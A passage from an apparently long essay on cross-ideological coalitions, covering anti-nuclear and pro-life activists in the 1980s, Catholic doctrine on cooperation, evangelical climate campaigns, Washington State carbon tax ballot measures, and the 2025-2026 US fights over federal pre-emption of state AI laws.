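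Crossed writes for the network that grew out of Loesch's group and tells the story from Loesch's side. The Boston members could have replied that they did not want to strengthen people who hoped to take away a right women had won only seven years earlier. A woman who expected to need that right might reasonably have felt less safe with Loesch in the coalition than with a communist. The coalition also had a practical reason to hesitate, since it risked losing its biggest chapter to gain a group that had barely formed.

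Loesch withdrew the application to avoid splitting the coalition. The two sides never agreed on terms for an alliance, and her group went on working against nuclear weapons under its own name. A rule against taking any position on abortion in joint literature would have met her original complaint, but it would not have satisfied people in Boston who objected to the group itself.

By the mid-1980s Prolifers for Survival had chapters in 25 American cities. In *Prolifers for Survival*, Dowell (1985) reported that about 60% of the group was Christian, mainly Catholic, and the rest unaffiliated. Dowell, a Christian feminist, heard Loesch speak when Loesch visited Britain. Loesch told audiences that a woman at a seminar had once asked her whether, if it was wrong for radiation to kill babies by accident, it was also wrong for people to kill them deliberately. Dowell was partly persuaded, but thought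 that Loesch paid too little attention to the position of women. Loesch rejected artificial contraception on ecological grounds, and Dowell objected that few women had enough control over their lives to do without it. A writer in *Peace News* was more hostile, reacting to the visit with a wish "to curl into a ball and puke".

Loesch met the same suspicion among opponents of nuclear weapons and opponents of abortion. She gave *Six-Day Fast for Life at an Abortion Clinic* (Loesch, 1985) the subtitle "Your kind never cares about war". The conservative activist Paul Weyrich had to defend working with left-leaning opponents of abortion. He told Christianity Today, in *Feminists against Abortion?*, that some of his allies saw this "as being in league with the Devil", but that a cause confined to the New Right would belong to a tiny minority.

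### The dispute over the New York rally

On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in United States history. Its theme, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", already went beyond Forsberg's single demand, and the organisers had spent much of the previous 18 months arguing about how much further to go.

According to The Nation's *Why the Spirit of June 12, 1982, Matters*, the rally committee disagreed about whether to address American military intervention more directly and how to bring more people of colour into the leadership. The Museum of the City of New York's *Nuclear Disarmament* also describes a dispute over whether to emphasise freezing the number of weapons or reducing it. By April the press had reported the quarrel, under the headline *War in Peace* (1982). Some groups brought their own demands to the rally.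 The Asian American Caucus for Disarmament's *Flyer Regarding June 12th Rally on Unconditional U.S. Disarmament, June 12 1982* (1982) was about disarmament by the United States alone, which Forsberg had deliberately avoided.

Cora Weiss, who ran the disarmament programme at Riverside Church in New York and helped to start the rally, thought a single-issue movement was impossible. The Arms Control Association quotes her as saying in October 1982 that "survival is not a single issue" and that people needed jobs as well as peace. Someone whose job or housing grant had been cut to pay for missiles might see no reason to march for a treaty that would not bring it back. A Republican in Vermont might vote for a freeze but not for higher welfare spending. The wider theme suited a rally, which needed committed people to turn up, better than a referendum, which needed a majority of voters.

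The committee for the Central Park rally did not apply SANE's old rule against communists. Michael Myerson, whom the Communist Party had asked to lead the US Peace Council, was one of the organisers (Myerson 2022, *Forty Years Ago, a Million People Descended on New York's Central Park*). Catholic priests marched too. The Catholic Church condemned both communism and abortion, so a priest deciding whether he could take part had to consider what his presence would contribute to other people's causes.

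### The Catholic doctrine of cooperation

Catholic theologians had been working on this question for about four hundred years. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, traces the main distinction to the century before 1679. The eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori adopted it, and it is now most closely associated with him.

Like the secular accounts of complicity, the doctrine concerns someone who helps another person do wrong. It classifies the help by the helper's intention, by how essential the help is, and by how closely it is connected to the wrong act.

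- Formal cooperation: the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention. The National Catholic Register's *Formal vs. Material* gives the example, from the church's point of view, of a doctor who prescribes contraceptives and intends the patient to use them. Formal cooperation is always wrong.
- Material cooperation: the helper does not share the intention but still helps. This can be right or wrong, depending on the circumstances.
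- Immediate material cooperation: the wrong could not happen without the help. NCBC's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, a Catholic bioethics text, rules this out for acts that are wrong in themselves.
- Mediate material cooperation: the help is indirect or inessential. Rozier (2012) gives the example of a technician who repairs a student's internet connection, which the student then uses to look at pornography.
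- Proximate and remote cooperation: these are degrees of closeness. A nurse in an operating room where doctors perform abortions cooperates proximately, while someone who delivers telephone books cooperates only remotely if a reader uses one to arrange an abortion.

Mediate cooperation is acceptable if there is a proportionate reason for it and no danger of scandal. A proportionate reason is a good important enough to justify the help, and the closer the help is to the wrong, the more important that good must be. Scandal here means leading other people to think that the wrong is acceptable, or to commit it themselves.

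The website Catholic Exchange adds passive cooperation, which means failing to prevent or denounce a wrong when one has a duty to. Silence can therefore count as cooperation, especially for people whose job is to speak out.

### A bishop beside an abortion-rights group

A bishop might want to join a march for the freeze, then learn that an abortion-rights group will walk next to his parishioners. He considers the march's cause good, but he regards abortion as the killing of an innocent person, so the wrong he might be cooperating with is the group's campaign for abortion rights.

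A Catholic marcher should start with his own intention. If he is marching for a freeze and does not want the group's campaign for abortion rights to succeed, he is not formally cooperating with that campaign. This would change if the organisers asked every participant to endorse a list of demands that included abortion rights and he signed it, because he would then be adopting that aim as his own, whatever he privately thought. Loesch therefore had good reason to worry about what was in the packet.

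The group ran its campaign before the march and will run it afterwards, so his help is not essential and any cooperation is mediate. It is probably also remote, because at most he makes the crowd larger and attracts a few photographers, who may also photograph the group's banner. If his diocese paid to print a joint leaflet with a paragraph on abortion rights, the help would be much closer, and he could easily avoid it by paying for his own leaflet.

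He then needs a proportionate reason. Preventing nuclear war is an enormous good, but his reason must rest on what his own presence adds. One more marcher among hundreds of thousands makes almost no difference, while a bishop may bring whole parishes with him and show hesitant Catholics that the freeze is a respectable cause. He should also consider whether he could achieve nearly as much by leading a separate procession or preaching about the freeze that Sunday.

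Scandal is the hardest problem for the bishop, because his fame makes his presence useful but also more likely to be misread. Catholics who see the photograph may conclude that he no longer thinks abortion very serious. He can reduce this risk by carrying his own banner and stating beforehand what he does and does not support. If he keeps quiet about abortion to please his hosts, he may be cooperating passively, since teaching is part of his office. If he takes these precautions, the doctrine would usually permit him to march.

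The abortion-rights group can reason the same way. Its members may believe that the bishop wants the law to force women to bear children against their will, and that this is a grave wrong. They do not share his aim, and his church will pursue it with or without them. But appearing beside him could make the church look like a friend of progressive causes, which they would consider a kind of scandal, so they too would have reason to bring their own banner.

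Some Catholics chose not to march even where Catholic doctrine allowed it. John Kavanaugh, a Jesuit who taught philosophy at St. Louis University, wrote in the Jesuit magazine America that he had refused to join marches against the bomb or the death penalty if they included groups promoting abortion or hatred of America. He had also refused to join anti-abortion marches that displayed only pictures of fetuses at 20 weeks, because the pictures misrepresented most abortions. He longed for a coalition that opposed war, abortion, the death penalty and the exploitation of workers, but never found one. Late in life he was unsure whether he had been too much of a purist, "a protest march of one marcher".

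### The bishops' letter of 1983

On 3 May 1983 the American bishops' National Conference of Catholic Bishops approved *The Challenge of Peace*, a long pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. Pattison quotes one of its drafters as saying that fewer than ten bishops voted against it. The bishops wrote that no government may deliberately attack cities full of civilians, even after an attack on its own cities. They could not imagine a situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, and they accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step towards disarmament.

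The bishops also recommended immediate, bilateral and verifiable agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems. Christianity Today called similar wording in an earlier draft "in essence, a nuclear freeze" (*The Bishops Debate the Bomb*). A later draft replaced "halt" with "curb", but the bishops restored "halt" at their final meeting (*Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms*, Christianity Today).

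Yet the bishops did not join the freeze campaign. They said nobody should identify their recommendation with any specific political initiative, and explained in a note that they had chosen their own wording for this reason. They also did not want anyone to use their words against particular measures. By acting in parallel with the campaign, the bishops avoided responsibility for whatever else its members wanted, while the campaign could still count the church as a supporter, as Wittner does.

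In the same letter, they told peace activists that abortion blunts people's sense that life is sacred. They asked how a society that allowed it could feel proper revulsion at the killing of civilians in war. They acknowledged that millions of people agreed with them about nuclear war but disagreed about abortion. Still, they pleaded with everyone who wanted to end war to begin by defending the unborn.

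### The consistent ethic of life

Cardinal Joseph Bernardin, the archbishop of Chicago, thought the bishops had linked abortion and nuclear war without arguing for the link. He made the argument in a lecture at Fordham University on 6 December 1983, *A Consistent Ethic of Life* (Bernardin, 1983). He started from the principle that it is always wrong to kill an innocent human being intentionally. Catholic teaching applies this principle to a fetus, which it considers human and innocent, and to the inhabitants of an enemy city. Bernardin argued that people could not successfully uphold the principle in one case while eroding it in the other.

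He then argued that anyone who defended the right to be born should also support the hungry, the homeless, undocumented immigrants and unemployed workers, which meant taking positions on taxes, welfare and health care. He extended the ethic to the death penalty and to American policy in Central America. He said these were distinct problems that needed separate treatment, but that success on any one of them required a general respect for life. He asked Catholics to state their convictions clearly and to test other people's logic without questioning their motives.

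Bernardin's proposal had an advantage over the freeze because its supporters would share a reason as well as a policy, as White wants allies to do. But it excluded most of the people who had voted for the freeze. Bernardin said that no other major institution held both of the bishops' positions. He hoped to persuade others in non-religious terms, but until he did, a coalition based on his principle would be much smaller than one based on Forsberg's proposal.

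The principle ruled out bombing civilians but did not require a freeze. The bishops treated a halt to new weapons as a practical judgment on which Catholics could differ, so a Catholic could accept the whole ethic and still believe that more missiles would keep the peace.

Many campaigners against abortion thought that linking it to nuclear war would dilute their cause. In 1984 most of the parish activists surveyed by the *National Catholic Reporter* were concerned about this, according to the newspaper's later article *Cupich calls for 'integral ethic of solidarity' at Fordham*. By the bishops' count, Americans had had about 15 million abortions since 1973, whereas a nuclear war was only a possibility. Someone who regarded each abortion as a death could think it wrong to make abortion one item on a long list. A politician who supported abortion rights could also claim to satisfy most of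 the list. Millies (2023), in *Cardinal Bernardin's 'Consistent Ethic of Life' still divides Catholics 40 years later*, notes that the controversy still troubled Bernardin three years after the lecture.

People in the peace movement objected that Bernardin was bringing abortion into the debate over nuclear weapons. Dowell reported that many of them welcomed the church's opposition to nuclear weapons but saw the "seamless garment", as Bernardin's ethic became known, as a smokescreen for its old teaching on sex and contraception. They had accepted the bishops as allies against nuclear weapons and now heard that consistency required them to change their minds about abortion. Feminists had further grounds for suspicion because the men proposing the principle would never be pregnant.

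New organisations took up Loesch's side of the argument. Christianity Today's *A New Political Group Will Oppose Abortion, Poverty, and Nuclear Arms* (1986) reported the founding of JustLife, which had evangelicals and Catholics among its officers and Loesch on its board. In 1987 Prolifers for Survival became the Seamless Garment Network. People who disagreed with its members about abortion or war would not have joined, so the members no longer had to ask whether they could work with such people.

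### What the freeze achieved

No freeze took effect while the campaign was at its height, but in December 1982 Congress voted to hold up money for manufacturing the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with this result and called it the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapon. The vote delayed the missile but did not cancel it. The campaign received much less news coverage after 1983 and merged with SANE in 1987.

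Wittner nevertheless considers the campaign a success. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, with protests spreading, he told his secretary of state that perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in the Soviet Union in 1985, often met Western campaigners and said their ideas had influenced him. The two governments then agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe, and by the early 1990s, Wittner writes, they had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons.

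The timing of Reagan's change of tone and the effort officials put into fighting the campaign both support Wittner. Reagan's national security adviser told Wittner that the White House had regarded the campaign as a serious threat to its weapons programme and to the 1984 election. The agreements themselves are harder to credit to the freeze, because they came after the movement had faded and when the Soviet Union had a new leader and a failing economy. Other historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, think that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for reasons of his own. George Bush, quoted by ZNetwork, claimed that Reagan's military build-up had destroyed the Soviet Union and that "all those nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War.

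Allied governments also pressed Reagan to negotiate. According to the History News Network, he committed to arms talks early in his presidency after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. Since Schmidt was responding partly to protests at home, European demonstrators may have mattered more than American ones. The Foreign Policy Association notes that when Reagan embraced disarmament, he took away much of the movement's support, and people forgot its demand to stop producing weapons and the material for them. The association suggests that a worldwide freeze might have kept India and Pakistan from acquiring the bomb.

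Nobody has measured how much Catholics added to the campaign. The bishops approved their letter six months after the big referendum victories, so the approved letter cannot have caused those victories, though the press had been discussing drafts since the summer of 1982. Loesch had few supporters, and her coalition was less willing to accept them than to accept the voters of western Massachusetts, whom nobody had asked about their views on abortion.

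## Climate campaigns: American evangelicals and the Washington carbon tax

Many opponents of abortion had resisted Cardinal Bernardin's consistent ethic because they feared it would make abortion one item on a long list. Conservative evangelicals raised much the same objection in 2006, when other evangelicals began to campaign against climate change. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. Most white evangelicals in the United States vote Republican, so environmentalists were unfamiliar allies for them. Ten years later, campaigners on the left in Washington State quarrelled over a carbon tax designed to attract conservatives. Both campaigns met some of their strongest opposition from their own side.

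### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

On 8 February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders published a statement, "Climate Change: An Evangelical Call to Action". According to Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006), they wanted a federal law limiting carbon dioxide emissions. The signers included the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges, leaders of the Salvation Army and other aid groups, and pastors of very large churches, among them the best-selling author Rick Warren, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *Evangelicals and the Environment* (Mohler, 2006), a conservative evangelical's response from the same day.

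The signers claimed that people were causing climate change, that it would hurt the poor most, that Christian morality demanded a response, and that the need to act was urgent. The blog post *Evangelical Climate Initiative* (2006) reproduces one of their religious reasons, that Christians love God the Creator and Jesus, "through whom and for whom the creation was made". They also called climate change a failure of stewardship, the duty to look after what God has made. In a preamble, reprinted in *Faith-based statements on Climate Change*, they said they were proud of evangelicals' long commitment to the sanctity of human life and pointed out that evangelicals had already taken up other issues, such as sex trafficking. They could therefore explain the campaign in terms of their own beliefs, as White's norm of coherence requires.

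Some supporters made clear that their other opinions had not changed. In 2005 Ted Haggard, then president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), said, "I am a white, heterosexual, conservative Republican evangelical, and I am an environmentalist" (Psaros 2006).

Evangelicals wrote the statement, mainly for other evangelicals, so it was closer to a parallel effort than to an alliance with the environmental movement. Environmentalists could welcome it without signing anything. Those who supported abortion rights or same-sex marriage still had a reason to hesitate to do so, since praise for the signers might raise the standing of churches that campaigned against both.

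### The opposing letters

The signers had hoped for the NAE's endorsement. Before the launch, 22 evangelical leaders, including James Dobson, the founder of the conservative Christian group Focus on the Family, asked the association to withhold it. They argued that evangelicals did not agree about global warming and that the subject would distract them from missions and evangelism. The Christian Century's *Evangelicals split on global warming* reports that Dobson's side was assured that the NAE would stay neutral.

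Other critics disputed the science and the remedy. In 2006 the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance published "A Call to Truth, Prudence, and Protection of the Poor", by the theologian E. Calvin Beisner and three co-authors, along with an open letter to the signers. The record of a U.S. Senate hearing reprints both. The paper argued that expensive energy would harm poor people more than a warmer climate would. Both camps appealed to the same duty to the poor but disagreed about the facts. McCammack, in *Hot Damned America*, calls their positions "distinct and irreconcilable" and says evangelical leaders had avoided any productive discussion between them.

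### The demand that Cizik go

Richard Cizik, the NAE's vice president for governmental affairs and chief lobbyist in Washington, kept speaking about climate change after the association declined to endorse the statement. On 1 March 2007, Dobson and 24 other conservative Christian leaders, none of whom belonged to the association, complained about him in a letter to the chairman of its board. Christianity Today's *Dobson, Others Seek Ouster of NAE Vice President* (2007) reports that they called his "relentless campaign" a threat to the NAE's "unity and integrity".

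They thought that evangelicals were joining the global-warming campaign uncritically and that church leaders lacked the expertise to settle a scientific question. Christianity Today's *Climate Change Is Here to Stay* (2007) quotes their further complaint that Cizik and others were shifting attention away from "the great moral issues of our time".

According to WWRN's *Evangelical Body Stays Course on Warming*, the signers included Paul Weyrich, who had earlier defended working with left-leaning opponents of abortion. His two positions are consistent if he judged an alliance by whether it helped a cause he already supported, because the abortion alliance brought new people into his own campaign, while Cizik was leading evangelicals into a campaign that belonged to others.

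The board met a week later in Minneapolis. Baptist News Global's *NAE board declines to repriment Cizik for global warming campaign* (2007) reports that it issued no criticism of Cizik. The board also reaffirmed that care for the environment, which it called "creation care", was an important moral issue. Leith Anderson, the interim president, supported Cizik's work on it.

### The resignation of December 2008

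On 2 December 2008 Cizik gave an interview to National Public Radio's *Fresh Air*. He spent most of it on the environment, but Christianity Today's *Richard Cizik Resigns from the National Association of Evangelicals* (2008) notes that he also spoke briefly about same-sex unions and Barack Obama. He said he now believed in civil unions for same-sex couples. Religion Clause (2008) adds that he supported government programmes supplying contraceptives to prevent unintended pregnancies. According to The Christian Century's *Beleaguered voice of evangelicals resigns* (2009), his critics also objected to his having voted for Obama in the Virginia primary, because Obama supported abortion rights.

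Cizik resigned on 10 December, after 28 years in the NAE's Washington office. Anderson told the board that Cizik had apologised and affirmed the association's values, but that leaders and members no longer trusted him to speak for them. In Christianity Today's *NAE President Leith Anderson on Richard Cizik's Resignation* (2008), Anderson described a consensus that Cizik's credibility as a spokesman was "irreparably compromised".

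People who fear that an alliance changes its members' other views can point to Cizik. The New Republic's *Greener Pastors* said during the 2007 dispute that conservative Christian leaders had "ample reason to fear" the growing evangelical environmental movement. Less than two years later, Cizik, the best-known evangelical climate campaigner, had also moved towards liberals on civil unions and contraception.

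But it is hard to tell whether his work on climate caused the change. He was willing to defy Dobson over global warming, so he may have been more independent than his colleagues from the start, and many Americans who had no interest in climate were also changing their minds about civil unions. Other evangelicals took up climate without a similar change of view. Rick Warren, for example, publicly supported a ban on same-sex marriage in California in the autumn of 2008.

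Hostility to environmentalism is a poor explanation of the NAE's decision, because Anderson, who agreed on Cizik's resignation in 2008, had defended him in 2007. Dobson and his co-signers had wanted Cizik out 21 months before the interview and may simply have found a better reason to remove him, but they did not run the association. Its leaders evidently thought evangelicals could disagree about the climate, but treated marriage as something like a protected commitment, so an NAE lobbyist who had never mentioned the climate would probably have lost his job for the same interview.

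The campaign may still have weakened Cizik's position. After two years of quarrels over global warming, he had powerful critics listening for a mistake and had used up some of his colleagues' patience. A spokesman who works with outsiders on one subject therefore has to be more careful than his colleagues about giving his own opinions on other subjects. Cizik might have kept his job if he had kept his change of mind private, but he announced it on national radio while he was the spokesman for churches that disagreed with him.

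### Initiative 732: a tax with conservatives in mind

The dispute in Washington State was about money. A carbon tax charges for each ton of carbon dioxide that a fuel will release, which gives people a reason to burn less. The economist Yoram Bauman founded the group Carbon Washington to put such a tax on the ballot, using British Columbia's 2008 tax as a model.

Under Initiative 732 (I-732), the tax would have started at $15 a ton in 2017, risen to $25 a year later and then climbed slowly to $100. The state would have given the money back in three ways, which Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax and Sales Tax Reduction, Initiative 732 (2016)* sets out:

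- The state sales tax would fall from 6.5% to 5.5%.
- Manufacturers' main business tax would almost disappear, falling from 0.484% to 0.001%.
- Low-income working families would receive a refund worth a quarter of their federal tax credit for earnings.

Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 0.0089 tons of carbon dioxide, so at $25 a ton the tax would add about 22 cents to the price. A family that bought 500 gallons a year would pay about $110 more, and would save that much through the lower sales tax if it spent $11,000 on taxable goods. The family would also pay more for heating, but it could come out ahead by driving less.

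The measure was meant to be revenue-neutral, meaning that the state would keep roughly none of the money. Its designers hoped that conservatives who opposed bigger government could accept a tax that replaced other taxes. Its supporters included the climate scientist James Hansen, more than 50 professors at the University of Washington and many local Democratic groups.

### Why much of the left refused

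The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a large coalition of unions, environmental organisations and racial-justice groups, had been preparing its own plan. *Weighing the Critiques of CarbonWA's I-732*, by Sightline, a Seattle research group that stayed neutral, examines the coalition's objections.

Many members wanted to spend the revenue on clean energy, on the neighbourhoods most harmed by pollution, and on workers who might lose their jobs. Jeff Johnson, president of the Washington State Labor Council, gave the unions' case in *NO on I-732* (2016). He argued that a higher price without public investment would leave people paying more for the same fuels, and that factories might move to other states, taking both the jobs and the pollution with them. The official estimate was that I-732 would cost the state's general fund $797 million over six years, and Johnson feared that schools and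 public employees would pay for it.

Sightline thought a steadily rising carbon price would achieve most of the emissions cuts by itself, because it would redirect private investment. It calculated that the tax was very close to revenue-neutral and that about 460,000 low-income working families would gain, some by more than $1,000 a year. Another 340,000 low-income families did not qualify for the refund, and some of them would lose money.

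The critics also objected to how Carbon Washington had written the measure. OneAmerica, which organises immigrants and communities of colour, said that those communities had had no meaningful say. Sightline agreed, but said the measure would still have left most low-income families financially better off. Sightline could not settle whether justice depends on who makes a decision or on who gains from it.

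The coalition said it had sought a compromise. Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation's First Carbon Tax* reports that Carbon Washington was committed to exchanging one tax for another. In Bauman's view, spending the tax revenue on the coalition's projects would have removed the main reason for a conservative to vote yes, but to the coalition, he was asking his natural allies to give up what they cared about for voters who had promised nothing in return.

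The quarrel divided groups that had worked together for years. The Labor Council and Washington Conservation Voters urged people to vote no, while other environmental groups only withheld their support. The Christian Science Monitor's *One state tests liberals' ability to rally around a carbon tax* carries a correction clarifying this difference. Audubon Washington, a bird conservation group, backed the measure even though it belonged to the coalition that refused to. Planetizen's *Why Don't Environmentalists Support Washington's Carbon Tax Measure?* quotes a columnist who called Audubon's position awkward.

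Conservatives did not make up for these losses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Climate change regulation starts to take shape in Washington State* (April 2016) observed that the design had brought opposition from the left without noticeable support from the right. The state Republican and Democratic parties both opposed the measure. A business association led the campaign against it, and the largest donor was the metals company Kaiser Aluminum. The Labor Council, which thought I-732 did too little for the climate, was therefore on the same side as companies that did not want to pay the tax.

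I-732 failed in November 2016, with 40.75% of voters supporting it. Carbon Washington had made its concession to conservatives in general, before any large conservative organisation had agreed to campaign for the measure. In an alliance, a partner could have negotiated the text and then asked its own members to vote for it. The defeat is therefore better evidence against making concessions before any partner has committed than against allying with conservatives who are willing to commit.

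### Initiative 1631: a design for the left

In 2018 the coalition proposed its own measure, Initiative 1631 (I-1631), which would have spent 95% of the revenue on clean energy, forests, and cleaner air and water. Washington State Wire described the promise of jobs as an effort to bring in unions, several of which had seats on the coalition's steering committee.

It did not completely unite the left either. The Washington State Building and Construction Trades Council belonged to the coalition and intended to stay involved in it, but told Washington State Wire that it opposed the initiative in its current form.

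Marinescu, Anderson and Shor (2019), in *It's Ideology, Stupid*, compare the two measures:

| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price per ton | $15 | $15 |
| Use of the revenue | Tax cuts and refunds | 95% on green projects |
| Intended to attract | Moderate Republicans | Unions, racial-justice and environmental groups |
| Votes in favour | 40.8% | 43.4% |
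| Supporters' spending | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Opponents' spending | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |

Supporters of I-732 spent more than twice as much as its opponents, so money does not explain the first defeat. In 2018, opponents of I-1631 spent almost twice as much as its supporters, mostly with money from oil companies, but it still did slightly better than I-732. With the left largely united behind it, I-1631 might have done better still against a weaker opposing campaign, but it fell more than six points short of a majority.

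### What the precinct results show

Marinescu and her co-authors used precinct results from Washington to study who supported each measure. They measured a precinct's ideology by its votes on other ballot initiatives, such as a higher minimum wage and stricter gun rules. These votes explained more than 90% of the variation between precincts in support for the carbon tax, and predicted it better than the Democratic share of the presidential vote did. Precincts with long commutes and large homes were less favourable, as one would expect if people worried about fuel bills, but this effect was much smaller than that of ideology.

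They also sorted precincts by their Democratic vote in the 2016 presidential election and divided them into ten groups with equal numbers of votes. I-1631 did 3.4 percentage points better than I-732 in the six most Democratic groups and 0.7 points worse in the four most Republican groups. Conservatives did prefer the tax cuts, but only slightly. Those four groups cast 40% of the vote, so the difference was worth 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 points statewide, and I-732 fell more than nine points short of passing.

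The two votes are an imperfect test of the two designs, because the later one took place in a midterm year and after a far more expensive opposition campaign, either of which could have changed the result. If the extra advertising turned conservatives against I-1631, the tax cuts were worth even less than 0.28 points. But if it mainly turned liberals against the measure, green spending may have been more attractive than the 3.4 points suggest.

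The 90% figure is the share of the variation between precincts that ideology explains, and it says little about the overall level of support. If every precinct had voted ten points more favourably in 2016, I-732 would have passed and ideology would have explained exactly as much of the variation. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2023), the published version of the research, partly attributes the average voter's opposition to expected energy costs. A campaign that convinced voters they would get their money back might therefore gain some support everywhere, even if conservative precincts stayed far behind liberal ones.

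Conservative voters may also have paid more attention to who supported the tax than to what it did. Bauman's list on Stand Up Economist, *Papers about I-732 and state-level carbon taxes*, includes research in which cues about the parties' positions polarised people's views of the policy. People who knew more about the policy were more polarised, so explaining the tax cuts more thoroughly might not have helped. If so, an endorsement from the state Republican Party could have helped more than another change to the tax rates.

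Opinion polls would have misled either campaign. Marinescu and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 Americans just before the 2018 vote and adjusted the sample to resemble the population. The adjusted survey predicted 66% support for I-1631 in Washington, 23 points too high. They found that people in Washington were 20 points less favourable than similar people elsewhere, and concluded that the two campaigns had put voters off. The abstract of the 2023 article no longer mentions the 20-point difference. In 2019 they expected that Vermont would narrowly support a measure like I-1631 if it could vote on one, but by 2023 they thought no other state was liberal enough.

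### A majority inside one camp

Marinescu and colleagues advised campaigners in liberal states to build a broad progressive coalition and concentrate on moderately liberal voters. They also suggested ordinary legislation in states where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship, including Washington. In 2021 Washington's legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act, which sets a falling limit on emissions, makes large polluters obtain a permit for each ton, and spends the proceeds mainly on climate and transport projects. The law included the cap and public investment that Johnson had asked for in 2016. Democrats had enough seats to pass it without Republican votes.

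Opponents then tried to repeal the law by ballot initiative, and in November 2024 a clear majority voted to keep it. This does not prove that the same voters would have adopted it. Anyone who was unsure could vote no to keep things as they were, which meant no carbon price in 2016 and 2018, but in 2024 meant keeping the carbon price and the projects it was already funding. Legislators had acted before most voters were ready, and the law then had time to gain supporters.

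This route depends on one party controlling the government, and its gains can be reversed when that party loses power. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 with Democratic votes alone, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the law's tax credits. Most other federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so their supporters usually have to win over some senators from the other party. Campaigners who seek those votes still have to keep the support of their own side. Bauman's opponents on the left helped to defeat his measure, though their own measure later failed in 2018.

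## Left and right against uncontrolled AI in the United States, 2025–2026

Yoram Bauman designed his carbon tax to please conservatives who had promised him nothing, and he lost much of the left's support as a result. Americans who worried about AI had an easier task in the summer of 2025, because they wanted to stop a measure and didn't have to redesign a proposal to suit a partner. Progressives, unions, religious conservatives and nationalists all opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, and it failed. Over the next year and a half, some of them tried to agree on what the government should do about AI, which was much harder.

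### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI to the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the budget bill that contained much of President Trump's programme. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the moratorium's supporters in the Senate, thought 50 sets of state rules would hold American companies back in global competition. The House passed the bill before most opponents had noticed the clause. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill without knowing about the moratorium and said she would have voted no if she had known.

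The opponents had very different reasons. Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that it would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but could not give up their power to protect their citizens. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that urges caution, told Woolf that many evangelicals were motivated by the belief that God made humans in his image and nothing should supersede them. On the left, Bernie Sanders feared that corporations would use AI at the expense of workers.

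Few of these people were trying to prevent a catastrophe. Paxton even said that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state". Their agreement was a practical arrangement that left their differences unresolved, and it held because they only had to vote no.

Shortly before the Senate voted, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then introduced an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

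The left could not have won this vote alone, because Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and could pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Even if all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to reach 51. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, so Blackburn could have been the fourth. The conservatives who pressured her may therefore have decided the outcome.

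The margin overstates how much the senators agreed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, recalled that at about one in the morning everyone realised "the votes weren't there". After that, senators who liked the moratorium had little reason to defend it in public. Cruz himself voted to remove it and later told Axios, "I still think we'll get there".

The two camps did not need an alliance to win. Bannon had influence over Blackburn that a union leader lacked, and he could use it without appearing beside Sanders. Each movement lobbied the politicians who listened to it, while two senators from different parties wrote the amendment. The result is good evidence that groups acting separately can block a measure.

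### Federal pre-emption after the vote

The technology industry still wanted a federal law that would pre-empt, or override, state laws, and it had practical arguments. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, complained that some states require companies to check users' ages while other rules restrict the personal data needed to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

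The administration and some members of Congress made several further attempts:

- November 2025: Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and accused some states of putting "DEI ideology", meaning diversity policies, into AI models, according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025).
- 11 December 2025: Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.
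- 20 March 2026: The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill with a three-year pre-emption of state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
- 1 July 2026: The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.
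- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports.

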